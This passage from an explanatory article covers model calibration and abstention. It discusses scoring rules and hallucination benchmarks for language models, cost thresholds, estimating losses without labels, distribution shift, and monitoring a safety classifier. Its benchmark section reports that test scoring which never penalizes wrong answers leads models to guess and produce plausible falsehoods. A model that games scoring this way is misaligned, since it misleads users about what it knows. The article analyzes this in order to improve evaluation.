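A model that is unsure can also decline to answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-c$ and an abstention scores 0. By the cost threshold from earlier, with a false alarm costing $c$ and a miss costing 1, a model with a chance $p$ of being right should answer when

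$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, the model should answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, it should always answer.

If a model guesses on 500 questions it can't answer reliably and is right 20% of the time, it adds 100 right answers and 400 wrong ones. When a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses $c$ points, guessing changes the score by $100 - 400c$, which is a gain only if $c$ is below 0.25.

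| Penalty $c$ | Answer if $p$ is above | Score from guessing on all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +100 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −300 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −1,100 |

As with other thresholds, overconfidence does harm only if it moves the model's confidence across the threshold. With $c = 1$, a model with a confidence of 0.60 on each of the 500 questions guesses on all of them. That confidence implies a gain of 100 points, but the model loses 300. With $c = 0$, even extreme overconfidence doesn't lower the score, because guessing is the best policy anyway.

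Many tests of language models use $c = 0$. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such scoring is a major reason models keep producing plausible falsehoods. In their account, some errors arise in pretraining because the model can't tell certain false statements from true ones. The errors then persist because developers optimize models for tests on which a guess can only help.

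The same incentive can operate during training. Yaldiz and colleagues gave zero reward to any response without a correct decision, so an abstention would have earned no more than a wrong answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) calls this encouragement to guess a key limitation of such rewards.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards are scored instead of adding more tests for hallucination. They argue that one extra test does little while the others still reward guessing. A penalty for wrong answers can make abstaining score better than guessing, but the model also has to identify which questions it is likely to get wrong.

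### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalize wrong answers. Its factual questions cover fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer them from memory. At launch, a right answer scored +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. This is the rule above with $c = 1$, so a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds 50%.

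The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong.

The figures for autumn 2026 come from two Artificial Analysis reports, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The two Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at maximum effort.

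| Model | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% | Second only to Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | About 65% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% | 48% |

The 65% for Claude Opus 5.5 follows from its net score of 48 and its hallucination rate. Among these four models, the ones that guess more also get more questions right. Some of their correct answers may be lucky guesses, but these models may also know more.

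Which model is preferable depends on $c$, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a right one. On 1,000 questions, Claude Opus 5.5 would give about 653 right answers and 174 wrong ones, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 580 and 46. Choosing Claude therefore adds about 73 right answers and 128 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if $c$ is below roughly 0.6. At the benchmark's penalty of 1, Carbon scores higher, with a net score of 54. Carbon gives more right answers and more wrong ones than the other Gemini model, and is preferable to it unless $c$ is above about 4.

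The rates also depend on the questions, so only results from the same version of the benchmark are comparable. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% and an accuracy of 50% for the model. On version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy, its hallucination rate was 4% and its accuracy was 48%.

None of these figures measures calibration, because the benchmark doesn't compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. The hallucination rate measures how readily a model guesses instead of abstaining. Suppose a model knows the answers to 500 of 1,000 questions and has the same 20% chance as before on each of the others. If it guesses on all 500 with a stated confidence of 0.20 and gets 100 right, it is perfectly calibrated on those guesses, but its hallucination rate is 100% because it answered the other 400 wrongly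 instead of abstaining. If it abstains on all 500, the rate is zero, even though its knowledge and its estimate of its chances are the same.

A high rate may therefore come from overconfidence, or from a model that answers even when its confidence is low. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found a similar split between two older open-weight models on a different test. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the facts in 38.8% of cases, but Llama hallucinated in 30% and Gemma in almost 59%, because Llama abstained much more often. Frequent abstention also leaves many questions unanswered. On the same test, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half of the questions.

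## Deploying a calibrated model

A team that deploys a network often can't check its answers, because the true outcomes arrive late or never. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. If the network's probabilities are calibrated for the cases it now receives, the team can still estimate how often the network is right and how much harm its mistakes cause. Calibration also requires labelled data, but the team can collect it before launch.

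### Estimating losses without labels

Suppose a model gives an event the probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$ in $N$ unlabelled cases. Let $\mathcal{L}(1,\pi)$ be the loss if the event happens and $\mathcal{L}(0,\pi)$ the loss if it does not. The 2026 essay from ICLR Blogposts derives this estimate for a calibrated model:

$$\text{average loss} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[\pi_n\,\mathcal{L}(1,\pi_n) + (1-\pi_n)\,\mathcal{L}(0,\pi_n)\bigr]$$

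The formula works because the event happens in a fraction $\pi$ of the cases with a stated probability of $\pi$. If the event is "the answer is correct" and each mistake has a loss of 1, the estimated loss is one minus the average confidence. An average confidence of 0.83 then gives an estimated loss of 0.17, which means an estimated accuracy of 83%.

The essay's main example is a bank that lends to applicants whose predicted probability of default is below a threshold. To put numbers on it, suppose a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $4,000. The expected profit on a loan is 1,000 − 5,000π dollars, which is zero at π = 0.20. The bank can therefore set its threshold at 0.20 before it has seen a single applicant. With 1,000 applicants in three groups, it can also predict its profit:

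| Probability of default | Applicants | Expected profit per loan | Total if the bank lends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 600 | $750 | $450,000 |
| 0.15 | 300 | $250 | $75,000 |
| 0.40 | 100 | −$1,000 | −$100,000 |

The bank lends to the first two groups and expects to earn $525,000. If the model overstates the second group's risk as 0.25, the bank turns these applicants away and forgoes $75,000. If the model understates the third group's risk as 0.18, the bank lends to them expecting to earn $10,000 but loses $100,000. In the essay's interactive version of the example, the bank likewise lends too little when the model overstates risk and too much when the model understates it.

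A model that gives every applicant the overall default rate, 0.115, is also calibrated. It predicts the bank's profit correctly, but the bank lends to everyone and earns only $425,000. The other $100,000 comes from discrimination, the ability to distinguish applicants who will default from those who will repay.

### When labels can replace calibration

With enough repayment records from similar applicants, the bank doesn't need calibrated probabilities. It can take any score that ranks applicants well, such as a credit score from 300 to 850, try every cut-off, and keep the one that would have earned the most. The essay shows that a score can lead to the same decisions as the true probabilities if it always rises with them. But the records must cover applicants on both sides of the cut-off. A bank that has only lent to people with scores above 650 can't tell from its own records whether a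 cut-off of 600 would have earned more.

Overconfidence is most likely to do harm in four situations:

- The decision uses the probability itself, as in a threshold derived from costs or a forecast of losses.
- The team has no labels from the setting where it uses the model, so it can't measure the real accuracy.
- Users have different costs, so no single tuned threshold suits them all.
- A system compares the outputs of several models.

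Choosing between models by their confidence can go wrong even if each model ranks its own answers well. Suppose a system runs two models on each question and keeps the more confident answer. One model has confidence near 0.95 and is right 80% of the time, while the other has confidence near 0.85 and is right 85% of the time. The system will always keep the less accurate model's answer.

### A working order

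For a team in any of these situations, a sensible order of work is:

1. Name the decision and the cost of each kind of mistake, and derive the threshold from them.
2. Check on labelled cases that the model's scores separate the cases that need different actions. If they don't, look for a better model, because recalibration won't add the missing information.
3. Fit the temperature on labelled cases that played no part in training the model or choosing it.
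4. Reset every threshold. One derived from costs stays at the same number, while one chosen for its workload needs converting.
5. Test the result on fresh labelled cases, especially near the thresholds, and with the people who will read the probabilities if there are any.
6. Monitor the model after launch, and repeat the earlier steps if the data or the model changes.

Step 3 needs fairly little data. In their 2021 experiments, Wang and colleagues varied the number of held-out examples from 1,000 to 5,000 on the three image data sets and from 200 to 1,000 on the forum posts. Temperature scaling reached a low ECE even with small sets. Histogram binning needed more examples, as expected, since it estimates a separate value for each bin. Cross-entropy also continued to outperform the penalties on confidence as the held-out set shrank.

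A very accurate model needs a larger held-out set, because the fit fails if the set contains no mistakes. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 200 examples.

Testing a model's calibration usually takes more labels than fitting the calibration method. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) treats the test as a check that the calibration error is below a chosen limit. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found that estimates of this error are less biased when the bins hold equal numbers of predictions than when they have equal width.

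A model with a low average calibration error can still be poorly calibrated near a decision threshold. To check, to within 4 percentage points, whether answers with a confidence near 0.80 are right 80% of the time, a team needs about 400 labelled answers in that range. If only 5% of cases fall there, a random sample would have to contain about 8,000 cases. The team can avoid most of that labelling by sampling only cases in the range.

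### When the data change

All of this assumes that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. To test what happens when they don't, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures at five strengths. A temperature fitted on undistorted images gave a low ECE under slight distortion, but the ECE rose sharply as the distortion grew. Calibration worsened less in ensembles of ten networks, and five networks gave most of that benefit.

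Newer pretrained models have the same weakness. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues showed this for satellite and aerial images in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which is unrelated to the time series paper of the same name and year. They trained simple classifiers on top of 16 image encoders, fitted temperatures on 400 clear images per data set, then added simulated cloud. The table shows ECE averaged over four data sets, with cloud at the middle of five strengths.

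| Encoders | Clear images | Cloudy images | Cloudy images, with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| General-purpose | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

Average accuracy over all 16 encoders fell from 84% to 34%, but confidence fell much less. Choosing the encoder with the lowest ECE on clear images would hardly have helped, because the encoders' ECE rankings on clear and cloudy images were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07, where 1 means the same order). The gain in accuracy from withholding the least confident 10% of answers also shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened. Replacing the final classifier with a Gaussian process, which models its own uncertainty, roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

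A real change of hospital also caused trouble, as the artificial clouds had. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) trained two networks on chest X-rays from one collection, CheXpert, and tested them on another, MIMIC-CXR. For fluid around the lungs, one network had an ECE of 0.181 on the new images both before and after temperature scaling. Across both networks and two conditions, scaling changed ECE by at most 0.006.

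The researchers also warn that scaling raised confidence in wrong predictions in all four cases. This is weaker evidence about the change of hospital than it looks, because any temperature below 1 raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike. The fitted temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82 because the networks were underconfident on the original images. DenseNet was better than ResNet at ranking images by the risk of a collapsed lung on the original collection (an area under the curve of 0.935 against 0.914), but worse on the new one (0.810 against 0.836). This comparison is also only suggestive, since the original test set had just 202 images and DenseNet's lead there may have been chance.

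On new data, a decision threshold can fail even more badly than the probabilities. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained a small classifier to judge whether a video model had seen enough evidence to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the classifier's accuracy was 14% with the old threshold and 87% with one chosen on the new data. The paper rules out temperature scaling as a remedy. This is certainly right for a threshold of 0.5, because scaling never moves a probability across that value. Relabelling helped when the share of positive cases had changed, but when the share had not changed, recalibrating with the same labels made accuracy slightly worse.

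### Correcting for a change

Some changes have a known correction. Suppose a disease becomes more common, but patients with it and patients without it look the same as before. If its frequency rises from $r$ to $r'$, the correct adjustment adds the same amount to every logit:

$$\ln\frac{r'}{1-r'} - \ln\frac{r}{1-r}$$

If the outcome's frequency rises from 10% to 35%, the adjustment adds 1.58 to the log-odds of each prediction, so a stated risk of 0.20 becomes 0.55. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes this adjustment and cites a finding by Li and Yang that 50 labelled examples from the new setting can restore most of the lost calibration. Fifty examples may be enough to fit one number, but they are far too few to confirm that the adjusted risks are accurate near a decision threshold.

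When the inputs change but the chance of each label for a given input does not, a team can give more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) lists the conditions for this, including that the old data must cover the kinds of input now arriving. If a calibration set contains only clear satellite images and cloudy ones start to arrive, no weighting can meet that condition.

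If the change is unknown in advance, a team can still choose methods that tend to stay better calibrated. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real changes, such as new scanners, regions and tissue stains. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated on changed data than networks trained from scratch. For single networks, the most effective correction was to fit the temperature on the ordinary calibration images plus about a tenth as many unrelated pictures of textures. This worked even for medical scans, presumably because pictures without a right answer raise the temperature.

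The improvement often came with worse calibration on unchanged data, so a team that expects little change may not want to make that trade. For ensembles, scaling after averaging was usually better on unchanged data, in line with Rahaman and Thiery's results, but Roschewitz and colleagues found that scaling each member first was better on changed data. Adding the unrelated pictures often made ensembles' calibration worse.

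### Errors that cancel between groups

A model can be calibrated on average because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in another, as with the sharp and blurred photographs in the first section. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, found this pattern on a version of CIFAR-10 with very unequal class sizes. After temperature scaling, the network stayed overconfident when it predicted common classes and underconfident when it predicted rare ones. Networks trained on such data often mistake a rare class for a common one but seldom the reverse, so their predictions of rare classes are more reliable than their confidence implies. The researchers therefore fit a separate temperature for each predicted class, which leaves the network's top answers unchanged.

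They used these corrections to estimate accuracy without labels after the data had changed, which is when a team most needs such an estimate and when it is least reliable. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier evidence that estimates based on confidence get worse under natural changes in data. Li and colleagues measured the errors over 197 changes in three classification tasks:

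| Method | Average error, one setting for all classes | Average error, separate settings per class |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature-scaled confidence | 7.3 points | 7.1 points |
| Share of answers above a cut-off | 4.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Temperature scaling, then the cut-off | 4.5 points | 2.9 points |

The cut-off method uses labelled data to set a confidence threshold so that the share of answers above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of answers above that threshold on new data is then the estimate of accuracy there. This estimate was more accurate here than average confidence, although the method does not treat confidence as a probability.

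These errors are small enough that the estimate can be used to warn of a large drop in accuracy. Even with separate settings for each class, estimates of sensitivity, the share of a class's real cases that the model finds, were off by 15 points on average. When the new data contained only the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, estimated accuracy was still off by 22 points with separate settings, compared with 27 without them.

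A team should test calibration separately for each group of people its decisions affect, as well as for each class. The cardiovascular calculator, for example, overestimated risk for Black men. Small groups have few labelled examples to test on, so *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) studies how to estimate accuracy and ECE, including for subgroups, from 20 to 100 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones.

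### Monitoring and replacing the model

Average confidence is an unreliable warning of errors, because a model can stay confident while its accuracy collapses, as happened under cloud. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) instead trained small probes on the internal state of a safety classifier, which blocks harmful exchanges with a language model. For each decision to block or pass an exchange, a probe estimates the probability that the decision is wrong. If the probes are calibrated for current traffic, the average of these probabilities estimates the classifier's error rate without labels.

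The monitor raises an alarm when decisions that are probably wrong become more common than in normal traffic. To test it, the researchers gradually added ten categories of harmful content that the probes had not seen in training. The monitor detected all ten in every run, typically when the new category made up about 11.5% of traffic. It can miss a change that leaves the probes' estimates about the same. An alarm is a reason to collect labels, since it does not measure the new accuracy.

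After an alarm, the deployer labels new cases, refits the probes on some of them and accepts the update only if it passes a test on others. This restored performance to within the set tolerances in 79 of 100 episodes without exceeding the labelling budget. The other 21 required retraining the classifier itself and then refitting the probes again.

Any change of model needs a new temperature, even if the architecture and data stay the same. On CIFAR-10, the 32-layer network of Wang and colleagues needed an average temperature of 2.51 after training with cross-entropy and 0.76 after training with focal loss. If a team replaced the first network with the second but kept the old temperature, an answer with a raw confidence of 0.90 in a two-class task would appear as 0.71 instead of the 0.95 that the right temperature would give. If the system sent all answers below 0.80 to human reviewers, they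 would receive many that the new model could have handled.

### Finding the cause before recalibrating

When a model is miscalibrated in a new setting, teams usually refit it there. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) argue that they should first find out why the probabilities are wrong. They agree that miscalibration can do serious harm. If a model's estimates of heart-attack risk are all 20 times too low, it still ranks patients correctly, but a patient with a 40% risk is told it is 2% and goes without preventive treatment. But they argue that a correction fitted without knowing the cause may be wrong for other hospitals, or may soon become wrong for the same one.

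In their example, Hospital A develops a model of cancer recurrence. Hospital B finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The cause is that the two hospitals' pathologists evaluate tumours differently. Which version is better depends on facts that the calibration data don't contain:

| Situation | Better version |
|---|---|
| A's method is typical and B's is unusual | The original, in most hospitals |
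| B's method is typical and A's is unusual | The recalibrated one, in most hospitals |
| Both methods are common | Whichever matches the hospital's method |
| A third method is also common | One of three versions, depending on the method |
| B is about to adopt A's method | The original, even in B |

The last case is the strongest argument for investigating before recalibrating, because the correction becomes harmful even in the hospital that supplied the data. The first case is less clear-cut. Recalibration would do harm there only if other hospitals adopted the recalibrated version, although Swaminathan and colleagues say it would do outright harm. Hospital B would still get better probabilities from that version for as long as the hospital kept its unusual method.

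Real causes of miscalibration can be just as specific. One model underestimated the risk of prostate cancer in newer patients, possibly because doctors had switched from taking six tissue samples per biopsy to taking twelve, which finds more cancers. A model of delirium in intensive care overestimated risk in other hospitals, perhaps because their sedation and admission policies differed. A hospital that knows this can compare its sedation practice with that of the original hospitals before it has collected any outcomes.

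Such investigations take expertise and good data, which a small hospital may lack. Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that even a partial explanation can lead to a better adjustment. A team that must act before it finds the cause can use a provisional correction if it applies the correction only in the setting that supplied the labels and rechecks it whenever local practice changes.
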